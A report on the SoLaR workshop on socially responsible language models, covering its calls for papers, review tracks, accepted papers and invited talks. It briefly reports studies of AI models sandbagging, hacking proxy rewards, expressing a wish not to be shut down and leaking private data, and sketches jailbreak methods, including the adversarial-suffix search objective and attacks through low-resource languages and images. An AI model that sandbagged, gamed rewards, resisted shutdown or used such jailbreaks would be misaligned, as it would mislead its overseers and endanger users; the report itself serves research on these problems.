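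The 2025 home page uses the 2023 wording again, and neither it nor the page for authors names the two communities. The only evidence that SoLaR was meant to connect them is therefore one paragraph from 2024 and what the organizers asked for in their calls.

### One list for both communities

In the 2024 call for papers, SoLaR's organizers asked for work on language models and related systems, such as language-model agents and models that also handle images. They listed nine topics and four more for sociotechnical work, with examples for each. The call's reference list contains 51 different works. Eleven of them appeared at FAccT or AIES, the two FATE conferences, and five have "aligned" or "alignment" in the title.

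For most topics, the organizers cited examples from both communities. Under security and privacy, they cited *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (FAccT 2022) and *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). The first argues that technical protections for people whose words end up in a model miss much of what people mean by privacy, because whether a sentence is private depends on who said it to whom. The second describes how a computer search can find odd strings of characters that make a chatbot comply with a harmful request.

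The examples for bias and exclusion came almost entirely from FATE and from language processing. *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (2021) found that GPT-3, when given the start of a sentence about two Muslims, often finished it with violence. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), by Blodgett and colleagues, examined popular tests that present a model with pairs of sentences, one of which is supposed to express a stereotype. Many of the pairs had faults, and in some it was hard to tell what the stereotype was, so a model's score on such a test may be weak evidence of whether it stereotypes anyone.

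Safety, robustness and alignment was a separate topic, and there the organizers cited *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), of which Krueger is a co-author. It deals with the problem of the coffee robot in general form. Suppose that a designer cares about a true reward but trains a program on a proxy, an approximation of it. Let J(π) be the true reward that a way of behaving π earns on average, and let J′(π) be its average proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two ways of behaving, π₁ and π₂, for which

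J′(π₁) < J′(π₂) but J(π₁) > J(π₂)

The program can raise its measured score by switching from π₁ to π₂ while doing worse at what the designer wanted. Krueger and his co-authors proved that this is very hard to rule out. If the program can choose any behaviour, including randomized ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks behaviours exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every behaviour the same score.

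Blodgett and Krueger, both on the 2023 team, were working on much the same problem, that a number can fail to measure what it is meant to measure. For Blodgett the number is a bias score that a company might publish, and for Krueger it is a reward that a program maximizes. This overlap is the best argument in the list for bringing the two communities together, but the organizers filed the papers under different topics and did not point out the connection.

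The organizers cited two papers on the development and deployment of models. *The Coloniality of Data Work in Latin America* (2021) is about the people who label training data for online platforms and have too little power over the technology. *Structured Access* (2022) is about letting outsiders use a powerful model through a controlled service without giving them the model itself, partly because they might gain too much power over it.

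The examples for auditing, red-teaming and evaluation were divided in a similar way. *AI Auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (2024) is about which audits have consequences for the company that built a system. For *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), researchers had a language model write test questions and used them on other models. One finding was that training on human feedback could make a model more likely to express a wish not to be shut down. The first kind of work examines what a product did to people, while the second tests for tendencies that may not have harmed anyone yet.

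Another topic was the harm that could come with new kinds of input and output, such as images. *Are Aligned Neural Networks Adversarially Aligned?* (2023) reported that attackers could alter an image so that a chatbot shown it would produce abusive text. *Debiasing Large Visual Language Models* (2024) is about a model's tendency to rely on what it learned from text instead of using the picture, not about prejudice, although its title sounds like the FATE counterpart. The two meanings of "bias" are an example, within a single reference list, of the shared words that Rubinov, Kondor and colleagues had warned about.

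The panels at Safe ML had expected to find the most common ground on interpretability. SoLaR's organizers grouped it with transparency and explainability. They cited *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), in which researchers at Anthropic traced small components inside language models that spot a repeated pattern and continue it. They also cited *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), which proposes that developers publish a short document with each model that covers, among other things, how well the model works for different groups of people. Both papers offer ways to learn more about a model, but a regulator could use a model card immediately and would have little use for a diagram of induction heads.

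The last two general topics were uses of language models for social good and perspectives from other fields. The papers cited for the first were *A Few Thousand Translations Go a Long Way!* (2022), on translating African news, and *Fine-tuning Language Models to Find Agreement Among Humans with Diverse Preferences* (2022). The papers cited for the second were *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), which compared the way technology companies fund universities with the way tobacco companies once did, and *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), on whether publishing AI research does more to help people who misuse it or people who defend against them.

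The four sociotechnical topics were economic impacts, risk assessment, regulation and philosophy. For economic impacts, the organizers cited *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), which estimates that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers. For regulation, they cited *Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety* (2023), which proposes safety standards for the most capable models, and *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which discusses how independent auditors could get access to systems that companies would rather keep closed.

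The works listed for "risk assessment" are *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* (2020), which critiques court risk scores, and an experimental study of how such scores change the decisions of officials who see them. A safety researcher would probably take the term to mean estimating whether a new model could help somebody build a weapon. Most language-model calls no longer mentioned automated decisions about people. This call still included them in its examples, but an author who read only the topic heading could easily have missed them.

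Work in philosophy was already connecting the two agendas. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, treats alignment as a question about which principles people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) offers human rights as one answer. Gabriel wrote it with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two of the best-known researchers in FATE, a year before SoLaR began.

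The reference list has a fault that makes it less useful to authors. Five works appear twice. Four of the repeats stand at numbers 25 to 28 and push later entries out of place, so most of the numbers from 25 to 37 in the call now lead to the wrong work. Someone interested in the effect on jobs who looked up number 34 would have found a paper on automatically auditing language models. The error probably arose when the organizers reused an older list, because the description of SoLaR on NeurIPS's site in 2023 already cites works 33 to 37 as evidence of "significant risks and harms". (All the works above have numbers that match their topics.)

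For the third edition, the organizers reused the list without removing its duplicates. SoLaR's *Submission Guide* (2025) has the same topics and the same works, the newest of which date from April 2024, more than a year before submissions opened on 5 June 2025. Researchers could still submit new work, but by not updating the list the organizers passed up one of their few ways to steer the workshop.

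### The sociotechnical track

In 2023 the organizers encouraged sociotechnical papers, but the description on NeurIPS's site does not mention a separate track for them, so one pool of reviewers probably read everything. From 2024 the organizers ran two review tracks, each with its own reviewers. The technical track was mainly for quantitative work, such as machine-learning experiments, algorithms and mathematical theory. The sociotechnical track was mainly for work on the effects of language models on society, including qualitative analyses, policy proposals and conceptual papers. As a rough guide, the organizers told authors that a paper suitable for FAccT or AIES would suit the sociotechnical track. They accepted position papers, which argue for a view, in either track.

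The organizers did not explain the split in the call, but a likely reason is that reviewers can misjudge papers outside their field. A machine-learning reviewer given a paper on who should pay when an AI agent causes damage may reject a good argument because it lacks data, or accept a bad one because he does not know the case law that refutes it. Likewise, few philosophers could check a proof about hackable rewards. SoLaR promised each paper at least two reviewers, so one badly matched reviewer could write half of a paper's reviews. At a workshop that computer scientists organized, a separate pool was probably the surest way to get papers on questions like liability reviewed fairly.

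However, reviewing is one of the few occasions when researchers have to read closely something they would not have chosen themselves. SoLaR's reviews were double-blind, so a safety researcher could in principle have weighed an argument from the other camp without knowing who made it, which rarely happens at a panel or on social media. Separate reviewer pools remove some of that opportunity. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count parallel tracks as a form of coexistence, which falls short of working together.

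The strength of this objection depends on how the tracks were divided. They separated papers by method, so each track mixed safety and FATE work. The general topics included bias and exclusion as well as alignment and jailbreaking, so the technical reviewers could receive both a statistical study of gender bias and an experiment on reward hacking. The sociotechnical pool would have received both a FATE critique of court risk scores and a paper advocating safety standards for the most capable models.

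The organizers' guide for authors blurred this distinction. FAccT publishes plenty of quantitative work, such as the 2018 prizewinner on fairness and accuracy. Under the guide, that paper belonged in the sociotechnical track, though it fit the definition of the technical one. A fairness researcher who followed the guide would have submitted to a different track from the alignment experiments, and the reviewers would have been separated by community after all. The published lists of papers do not give the track, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happened.

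The tracks did separate technical work from policy work, although dialogue between the two was the other half of the organizers' announced aim for 2024. The separation seems to have ended with the reviews, since the 2024 schedule has a single two-hour poster session for everybody. The organizers could also have sent each sociotechnical paper to an extra reader from the technical pool, and each technical paper to one from the sociotechnical pool, to comment without a vote. That would have kept the expert judgement and some of the contact, but volunteers would have had to write roughly 50% more reviews.

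In 2025 the organizers redefined the tracks on the home page. They renamed the first track "ML", for machine learning, and reserved it for mathematical, algorithmic and computational papers. The sociotechnical track now took empirical work outside the usual methods of machine learning, such as research on human participants, as well as theory, philosophy and policy. Position papers moved there too. The new definition is better in one respect, because it drops the comparison with FAccT and AIES and depends only on the kind of work a paper contains.

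Unfortunately, the organizers left the 2024 definitions in the *Submission Guide*. Suppose a team had tested on 500 volunteers whether talking to a chatbot changes political opinions. This quantitative experiment would most naturally go to the technical track under the guide, but it clearly belonged in the sociotechnical track under the home page. The team would have had to guess, and its choice would have determined whether psychologists or programmers read the paper.

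The home page also assigned the nine general topics to the ML track, apparently without anyone checking whether they fitted. As a result, *The Coloniality of Data Work in Latin America* and *The Grey Hoodie Project* appeared as example submissions for a track meant for mathematical and computational papers.

### Submission rules and numbers

Some of the other rules suited people from outside machine learning. The organizers excluded scientific papers that had already appeared in an archival venue but welcomed non-scientific papers that had, as long as the venue was outside machine learning. A law professor could submit an argument already published in a law review and hear what engineers thought of it. SoLaR published no proceedings, and authors could see their reviews.

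Other rules suited authors from computer science. Papers could run to five pages, excluding references and appendices, which is normal for a machine-learning workshop but very short for a legal article. Authors had to use the official style file of a machine-learning conference, which meant writing in LaTeX, a typesetting system common in mathematics and computing. The organizers provided an online template. They encouraged, but did not require, a statement on a paper's ethical aspects and future consequences for society.

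SoLaR's reviewers had 25 days in 2024 and 27 in 2025, compared with four at ResponsibleFM in 2025. SoLaR's accepted authors had 66 days to arrange their trip to Vancouver and 78 for Montreal, time that matters most to people who need a visa.

SoLaR accepted 71 papers in 2024, by a count of the programme on NeurIPS's site, and 25 in 2025, by a count of SoLaR's list. The organizers did not publish the number of submissions with either list, so the acceptance rates are unknown. The share of papers that came through each track is also unknown. The fall may be due more to the move from NeurIPS to COLM, a far smaller conference in only its second year, than to less interest in the subject. The team that proposed the third SoLaR presumably reported attendance for 2024 in the post-mortem that COLM required, but the 2025 home page does not include the figure.

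## The papers SoLaR accepted

SoLaR accepted 156 papers over three years: 60 in 2023, 71 in 2024 and 25 in 2025. NeurIPS published the abstracts for 2023 and SoLaR published those for 2025, but the NeurIPS page for 2024 has only titles and authors. None of these lists groups the papers by subject, so the counts below are based on reading every abstract for 2023 and 2025 and every title for 2024. Another reader would classify some of the papers differently.

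### Counting by theme

Each paper has one theme, based on its main research question. Bias and representation covers how models or data sets treat, describe or serve different groups. Privacy covers what outsiders can learn about people from a model or from the data those people give it. Robustness and misuse covers attacks, defences and the detection of machine-written text. Alignment covers methods for training a model to do what people want, as well as work on what that means or how it goes wrong. Interpretability covers how models work internally, and governance covers rules, oversight and access.

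A separate count covers papers that address the concerns of both communities. A paper must deal with how AI treats particular people or groups, or who is responsible for harm, and also with whether a model is reliable, controllable, aligned or open to misuse. A passing mention of either is not enough.

| Theme | 2023 (abstracts) | 2024 (titles only) | 2025 (abstracts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and representation | 11 | 10 | 3 |
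| Privacy | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Robustness and misuse | 7 | 13 | 8 |
| Alignment | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Governance | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Other | 16 | 27 | 9 |
| Total | 60 | 71 | 25 |
| Concerns of both communities | 10 | at least 6 | 5 |

Some placements are debatable. Alan Chan, David Krueger and two colleagues argued in 2023 that cheap ways of retraining downloadable models make those models easier for malicious people to use. That paper is under governance because it covers the consequences of releasing models publicly, but it could as easily go under misuse.

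"Other" is large because many papers were about testing. Ten of the sixteen in 2023 are about how to evaluate or compare models. In 2024, at least eight of the 27 are about what advanced models can do or hide, including several on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Those eight are AI safety papers, so the alignment row understates how much safety work SoLaR accepted that year.

SoLaR was better at attracting fairness researchers than Safe ML had been in 2019. Faiza Khattak, who ran the ReLM workshop two months after SoLaR 2023, co-authored two of that year's eleven SoLaR papers on bias. But the share of papers on bias fell from 18% in 2023 to 12% in 2025, while the share on robustness and misuse rose from 12% to 32%. SoLaR accepted only 25 papers in 2025, so two or three submissions could have changed either of that year's figures noticeably.

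The drop in interpretability papers is harder to attribute to chance, even allowing for 2024 papers whose titles obscure their use of interpretability methods. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, for example, is counted under alignment, though it uses a probe, which is a tool for reading a model's internal state. Despite the Safe ML panels' hopes for interpretability, no 2025 paper had it as its main subject.

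### Papers with a stake in both fields

Judging by abstracts, ten of the 60 papers from 2023 (one in six) and five of the 25 from 2025 (one in five) meet the test for both communities. At least six titles from 2024 do too, and the real number is probably higher, since a title leaves out most of what a paper is about. Papers that don't meet the test could have gone to a workshop for one community or to a general machine-learning event.

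Three of the ten papers from 2023 are about whose preferences a model should follow. Three more are about responsibility for powerful models, including the one by Chan, Krueger and colleagues. Another of these is about how outsiders could scrutinize the most capable models. Its authors include both Markus Anderljung, who works on the governance of advanced AI, and Rumman Chowdhury, who used to lead Twitter's machine-learning ethics team. The remaining four are a survey of trustworthiness, a method for making models forget harmful behaviour or a user's data, a method for choosing prompts that limits both the worst answers and the gaps in quality between users, and the winner of the best paper award.

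### A safety gap that follows language

Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach won that award for showing that GPT-4's safeguards were much weaker in languages with little training data than in languages with more. Developers had mostly used English to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, and the refusals did not carry over well.

Speakers of low-resource languages have long received worse technology, a problem familiar to fairness researchers. "Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4", by Yong, Menghini and Bach, shows that this neglect now endangers everyone, because anyone who wants to misuse a model can look for the language in which it is least protected, even one they don't speak. Of the papers SoLaR accepted, it is the clearest case of an inequality that is also a safety problem.

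Both communities can support training and testing safeguards in many more languages, but their interests could still conflict. A developer in a hurry could make the model refuse all requests in poorly covered languages. That would close the security hole, but it would cut off the people whose languages the developer had neglected. The paper's call for safeguards with wide language coverage rules out this shortcut, but a company that measured only successful attacks would have no reason to avoid it.

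Later SoLaR papers took up the subject. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* was one of the six papers the organizers chose as spotlights in 2024. In 2025, Keenan Samway, Rada Mihalcea and Zhijing Jin tested eleven models in eight languages on 1,152 invented scenarios, each involving a conflict with one of 24 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The models endorsed limiting people's rights more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Romanian. Chinese text is plentiful, so scarce data cannot explain that difference. The study measured judgements rather than refusals, so it does not show whether the gap that Yong and colleagues found has narrowed in newer models.

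Two other papers in 2023, at least three in 2024 and three in 2025 were mainly about defeating safeguards.

### Whose preferences a model learns

Many developers align a chatbot by giving it written principles, such as a rule against being hateful, but whoever writes the principles may build in their own preferences. In *Social Contract AI*, Fränken, Kwok and colleagues (2023) instead tried having the assistant infer a group's norms by watching its members interact.

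Fränken and colleagues used the ultimatum game, in which one player offers another a share of a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the second player refuses. The "users" were copies of GPT-4 under a shared instruction, such as to be selfish when making offers. Selfish users offered 0% of the money and altruistic ones 100%. The assistant, also GPT-4, started with a random policy. After each of five rounds, a separate copy of the model read the record of the games and rewrote the assistant's policy to fit the users better. In the main setting, each round had eight games between users and two between the assistant and a user. They ran every setting 20 times.

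When all users shared one norm, the assistant's offers closely matched theirs after a single revision. It did much worse when the goods changed. After learning to be selfish with dollars, it divided grams of medicine with offers close to those of the altruistic policy the researchers had started it with. It also learned more slowly when altruistic users were rude, and had not fully caught up after five rounds.

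The result for mixed groups is the most relevant to fairness. When 80% of users were selfish and 20% altruistic, about 80% of the runs ended with a selfish assistant and about 20% with an altruistic one. These proportions match the group's, but in any single run the assistant adopts one faction's norm instead of a compromise, and everyone else has to live with it. Fränken and colleagues suggested letting an assistant learn several policies within a run.

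Another weakness is that no people took part in the study. Two of the researchers, Kanishk Gandhi and Noah Goodman, returned to the workshop in 2024 with a paper on designing public policy by eliciting and simulating human preferences. At the 2025 edition, Jinsook Lee and colleagues compared the college admissions essays of 30,000 applicants with essays by language models, some of which had received an applicant's demographic details. The details did not make the models write like the corresponding groups. Essays written with and without them resembled each other more than they resembled human writing, so simulated altruists may also differ from real ones.

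Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell dealt with disagreement among real people, in a 2023 paper called *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*. Developers commonly show annotators (people paid to judge a model's output) two answers, ask which is better, and fit a score s to every answer so that

P(a preferred to b) = exp(s(a)) / (exp(s(a)) + exp(s(b)))

The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent differences in what annotators want. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the judgements but is missing from the data, such as an annotator's values, a lapse of reasoning, or a change in the instructions between two batches of data.

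They proved that standard methods then combine people's judgements by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. The rule counts how many people prefer an answer and ignores how much they care. Suppose ten annotators compare a joke with a plain answer. Six would rate the joke 10 out of 10 and the plain answer 9. The other four, who belong to the group that the joke mocks, would rate it 0 and the plain answer 10. The plain answer has the higher average rating, 9.4 against 6, but the joke wins six comparisons out of ten. The joke therefore gets the higher score (by about 0.4 in the formula above), and training pushes the model towards it.

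A fairness researcher would see a majority overriding a minority here, while a safety researcher would see a reward that misrepresents what people want. Siththaranjan and colleagues also pointed out that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences to influence the model. They proposed estimating a distribution of scores for each answer. The joke's scores would then split into two clusters, and a cautious developer could have the model avoid answers on which people disagree so sharply. In their experiments with chatbots, this also made the models significantly harder to jailbreak.

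Two papers in 2024, *PAL* and *Beyond the Binary*, were on learning from diverse preferences. In 2025 Ali Falahati and colleagues were more pessimistic in *The Alignment Game*. They modelled a developer and the public each filtering a model's outputs before those outputs become its next training data, and proved that no alignment process based on the Bradley–Terry formula can be stable, preserve diversity and match the values of both the developer and the public. Even when a distribution of scores shows the conflict between those values, someone still has to decide how to resolve it.

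### Measuring misogyny, and measuring models

*Subtle Misogyny Detection and Mitigation* (Sheppard, Richter and colleagues, 2023) addresses prejudice that a list of offensive words would miss. The researchers built a data set, Biasly, from the subtitles of North American films, and experts from several disciplines and the annotators helped design it. Its labels can be used to train a program to decide whether a line is misogynistic, score how severe it is, and rewrite it. The severity score suits the subject because people who agree that a line is sexist may well disagree about how bad it is.

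Film dialogue is useful because it contains casual prejudice that hardly anyone would report as abuse. But scriptwriters invent the speakers, sometimes to show that a character is a misogynist, and subtitles leave out the tone of voice and what happens on screen.

Later researchers have cited Biasly without always using it. *BiaSWE* (2025), an expert-annotated data set that its creators believe is the first resource for detecting misogyny in Swedish, mentions Biasly as an example of work on less explicit misogyny. *RAGing Against Misogyny* (2026), on explaining implicit misogyny, used 1,120 Italian Facebook comments and 2,344 English messages from other collections. The researchers acknowledged that the English set has more slurs and explicit jokes than the Italian one. Biasly was meant to supply subtler English material. At SoLaR in 2025, two researchers returned to a vocabulary-based approach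 with a tool that marks biased words in Icelandic using a list of more than 2,000 terms. A list is a sensible start for a language with few resources, though it will miss a sexist sentence made of ordinary words.

In *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?* (2023), Florian Dorner, Tom Sühr and colleagues asked whether a test designed for people measures anything when a language model takes it. They were responding to the popularity of giving chatbots personality questionnaires. These questionnaires contain reverse-coded items, pairs like "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted", so that nobody can get a high score by agreeing with everything. The models often agreed with both statements in a pair.

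The scoring then hides the contradiction. Suppose answers run from 1 to 5 and a model answers 4 to both statements. The tester reverses the second answer to 2, which gives an average of 3, so the model looks moderately outgoing even though it contradicted itself. Dorner and colleagues also told models to play particular personality types. People's answers to these tests vary along five separate dimensions, but the models' answers did not separate so clearly. The researchers concluded that nobody should interpret a model's score as if it were a person's.

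Blodgett, one of that year's organizers, had made a similar objection to tests of stereotyping. It matters just as much for safety, because a developer who reports that a model is "agreeable" or has no wish for power may be relying on a questionnaire that the model answers incoherently. In a related paper at the same workshop, Mengxin Wang gave GPT-3.5 the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which people typically contradict themselves. The model also contradicted itself, but in the opposite direction.

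No later SoLaR paper appears to repeat Dorner's experiment, but two from 2025 strengthen the general point. Samway and colleagues found noticeable differences between what models endorsed on a rating scale and what they wrote in open-ended answers about human rights. Khaoula Chehbouni and colleagues used measurement theory from the social sciences to examine models that grade other models' writing, and concluded that researchers had adopted these automatic judges faster than they had checked them.

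### What forgetting does to fairness

Privacy law in some places lets people demand that a company delete their data. If the company has trained a model on that data, it may also have to remove the data's influence from the model. Retraining a large model from scratch for each request costs too much, so researchers are working on cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning.

*FairSISA* (Kadhe, Halimi and colleagues, 2023) examined SISA, a popular method for deleting people's data from a model. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, called shards, and trains one model on each. The models classify a new text by majority vote. When someone asks for deletion, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contains that person's data. The deletion is exact because the new model is trained without that data, whereas many rival methods only approximate this.

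Kadhe and colleagues tested classifiers that recognize toxic text. They divided the texts by whether they contained terms related to a sensitive topic such as religion or race, then applied equalized odds, one of the two fairness definitions that Liao and Naghizadeh had tested. Here Y is 1 if the text is really toxic, Ŷ is the classifier's answer, and A records whether the text mentions the topic. A classifier violates equalized odds if, for example, it flags harmless sentences about religion more often than other harmless sentences. Kadhe and colleagues found that SISA can make a classifier less fair. The loss of fairness comes from training in shards, so it may occur before anyone has asked for a deletion.

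Their solution leaves the models alone and changes the answers. It builds on a method by Moritz Hardt (who ran the 2014 fairness workshop) and colleagues, in which a developer chooses four probabilities:

p(y, a) = P(Ỹ = 1 | Ŷ = y, A = a)

Ỹ is the corrected answer. If the classifier flags too many harmless texts about religion, the developer can clear a certain share of those flags at random. The best four values satisfy equalized odds with the fewest serious errors. Finding them is a linear program, a standard optimization problem that computers solve quickly.

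Kadhe and colleagues studied three ways to correct the combined predictions of several models for fairness. The first takes a majority vote and then corrects the result, and the second corrects each model before the vote. The third, which they designed, replaces the majority vote with a method that uses the individual answers, so it can treat a 5–0 vote differently from a 3–2 vote. They proved that this third method gives an optimal fair predictor, and tested all three on three types of language model.

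The method is limited by its definition of fairness. It compares groups of texts, so a classifier could pass while treating writers differently. The test could miss the bias that Maarten Sap had found against posts in African American English, since many such posts mention neither race nor religion. Equalized odds also relies on correct labels, and Liao and Naghizadeh had shown that it is not robust to prejudiced ones. If annotators judged texts about Islam more harshly, the correction would preserve their error.

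*To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023), published ten months earlier, conflicts with the finding about SISA. It used four measures of fairness and found no significant effect from SISA in the initial training. Kadhe and colleagues described theirs as the first such study on large language models, so the difference may come from the models or the task. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) cites FairSISA, but the citation does not resolve the disagreement.

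*Disentangling Biased Knowledge from Reasoning in Large Language Models via Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses unlearning to make models fairer, by locating the parameters associated with biased knowledge and updating only those. It reports 14.7% better fairness accuracy and 62.6% better reasoning performance than existing methods. This doesn't contradict Kadhe and colleagues, because a developer who deletes one person's records isn't choosing them to improve fairness, but it does mean that "unlearning harms fairness" would be too broad a conclusion. A 2025 SoLaR paper tested eight unlearning methods on three families of models and found that at least one left supposedly deleted knowledge recoverable. An exact method like SISA avoids that problem, so a developer may have to weigh its stronger guarantee against a possible loss of fairness.

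### Oversight after release

In *Post-Deployment Regulatory Oversight for General-Purpose Large Language Models*, a paper without experiments, Carson Ezell and Abraham Loeb proposed an additional layer of oversight to monitor harms that cross sectors, investigate them, and hold the developer of the underlying model accountable. American regulators each supervise one sector, but companies in every sector may build on the same few models. A fault in one model could mislead both hospital patients and bank loan applicants, and neither regulator would see the whole pattern. Ezell and Loeb thought the new oversight might require a new federal agency, and took the procedures of existing agencies as precedents.

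The proposal suits both communities, since the same investigators could look into both discrimination and dangerous failures. It would also give an official use to the kind of evidence FATE researchers gather about what a system has done to people. Most governance work on advanced AI at the time focused on checks before release. Another paper on the 2023 list, by Ross Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, proposed an international consortium to evaluate the risks of new models.

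The paper by Chan, Krueger and colleagues points to a difficulty for Ezell and Loeb. An agency can question a company that runs its model as a service. But once people can download a model and cheaply retrain it, responsibility for harm spreads over many parties, and the original developer may not know what they have done with the model. Because a car manufacturer's customers rarely redesign their cars, precedents from other agencies may be a poor guide here.

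The 2024 edition had seven papers on governance. In one, Merlin Stein, Jamie Bernardi and Connor Dunlop called on governments to increase and interconnect their monitoring of AI after release, which is close to what Ezell and Loeb wanted. Two others dealt with liability for AI agents. None of the papers accepted in 2025 was mainly about governance, although the sociotechnical track still invited papers on it.

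## The talks and panels at SoLaR

NeurIPS did not let organizers give talks at their own workshops, so SoLaR's teams relied on invited speakers to make their case. They chose fourteen speakers over three years and held an hour-long panel at each NeurIPS edition. Talks, panel and posters ran one after another, so anyone who stayed all day heard from both communities.

### The three programmes

Each invited talk in 2023 and 2024 lasted 40 minutes. In the titles, LLM stands for large language model, NLP for natural language processing, and RCT for randomized controlled trial.

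**NeurIPS, New Orleans, 16 December 2023**

| Speaker | Talk | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Diyi Yang | *LLM As A Cultural Interlocutor? Rethinking Socially Aware NLP in Practice* | Language processing |
| Deborah Raji | *Grounded Evaluations for Assessing Real-World Harms* | Algorithm audits |
| Anton Korinek | *Economic Disruption and Alignment of LLMs* | Economics |
| Yejin Choi | *Can LLMs Keep a Secret and Serve Pluralistic Values?* | Language processing |
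| Andy Zou | *Universal Jailbreaks* | Safety and robustness |
| Owain Evans | *Can LLMs reason without Chain-of-Thought?* | Alignment |

**NeurIPS, Vancouver, 14 December 2024**

| Speaker | Talk | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Been Kim | *Towards Interpretability for Humanity* | Interpretability |
| Zico Kolter | *LLM Robustness: Recent progress and the challenges ahead* | Robustness |
| Rida Qadri | *AI's Cultural Futures: Designing for a Culturally Rich World* | Culture and technology |
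| Peter Henderson | *Aligning Machine Learning and Law for Responsible Real-World Deployments* | Machine learning and law |
| Hannah Rose Kirk | *A Tale of Two RCTs* | Human feedback and social effects |

**COLM, Montreal, 10 October 2025**

| Speaker | Talk | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Yulia Tsvetkov | *Safety and Ethics of Agentic LLMs in Health Domains* | Language processing |
| David Duvenaud | *Alignment is Not Enough: Anticipating Post-AGI Power-Seeking by Institutions and States* | Machine learning and alignment |
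| Golnoosh Farnadi | No title listed | Algorithmic fairness |

Among the speakers, Raji, Qadri and Farnadi most clearly represent FATE, and Evans, Zou and Duvenaud represent AI safety. The organizers balanced the two fields better among the speakers than on their own teams.

SoLaR gave accepted papers more time in its second year. The NeurIPS schedule for 2023 lists 90 minutes for posters and three five-minute author talks. The 2024 schedule lists a two-hour poster session, six author talks of about ten minutes each, and one fewer invited talk. Fairness and alignment researchers are most likely to talk to each other at the posters, so the change suited the workshop's aim of dialogue.

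### Harms on record and harms on demand

The title of Deborah Raji's 2023 talk, *Grounded Evaluations for Assessing Real-World Harms*, fits an argument she had been making in papers for several years. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), she, Elizabeth Kumar, Aaron Horowitz and Andrew Selbst argued that critics and promoters of AI tend to make the same mistake of assuming that a system works and then discussing whether its use is ethical. Many systems do not work. Some attempt the impossible, some contain engineering mistakes, some fail only after release, and some never had the abilities that the vendor advertised.

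In 2021, researchers in Michigan tested a program sold by the medical-records company Epic to warn of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Across 38,455 hospital stays, the program raised alerts in 18% but missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was right, though Epic had reported considerably better accuracy. An ethicist who asked only whether doctors should defer to the program would have missed the more basic problem that it was inaccurate.

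A grounded evaluation, in this sense, starts with a place where people use the system, and asks what happens to them and who is harmed by the errors. Outsiders should be able to carry it out. Raji had evidence that outside audits change products. In 2019 she and Joy Buolamwini retested face-analysis software from three companies, which Buolamwini had publicly shown to misjudge the sex of darker-skinned women. The companies' error rates for those women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit had not covered misjudged 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women. The comparison is small, and better accuracy doesn't settle whether the police should use such software, but few evaluations have so visible an effect.

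Andy Zou, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, looked for faults in the opposite way. Zou's talk shares its subject with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which the SoLaR organizers also cited in their calls. Zou and his co-authors, Kolter among them, wanted a string of text that an attacker could add to any harmful request. Write x for the request, s for the added string and t for the first words of a compliant answer, such as "Sure, here is". The search looks for the s that minimizes

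L(s) = −log P(t | x, s)

A lower L means that the model is more likely to begin by agreeing, and a model that does so tends to carry on. To find a string that works generally, the researchers added up L over many requests and several models that anyone can download. They then tried the resulting strings on commercial models whose workings they could not see. At least one of several strings worked for 87% of harmful test requests to GPT-3.5, 47% to GPT-4 and 2% to Claude 2.

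Raji's method needs a system already in use, so it can come too late for the people who were hurt. Zou's method finds a weakness before anyone exploits it, but it doesn't show how many people will, or whether the answers they get are worse than what a search engine would have given them. A FATE critic can fairly object that the percentages it produces don't identify anyone who was harmed, while a safety researcher can answer that nobody should wait for victims when the harm could be very large. Each side can accept the other's method without giving up its own, and both talks assume that a developer's own tests are not enough.

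### Whose goals, whose secrets

In *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Avital Balwit had already drawn a distinction that lets FATE's concerns be described in the vocabulary of safety. A system is directly aligned if it does what its operator wants, and socially aligned if it also takes into account its effects on everyone else. A program that replaces a firm's clerks as the firm intended is directly aligned, even if the clerks end up worse off. Engineers can improve direct alignment with better training methods. Social alignment involves a conflict of interest, so Korinek and Balwit thought it required governance, meaning laws and norms that bind developers and operators.

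Choi's 2023 talk covered a different conflict, between being helpful and being discreet. She had just co-written *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023) with Tsvetkov, Sap and four others. The paper uses contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits its context. A patient's diagnosis may go to a nurse but not to the patient's employer. In the paper's tests, GPT-4 revealed private information in contexts where people would not 39% of the time, and ChatGPT 57%. The models still leaked private information when told to protect privacy.

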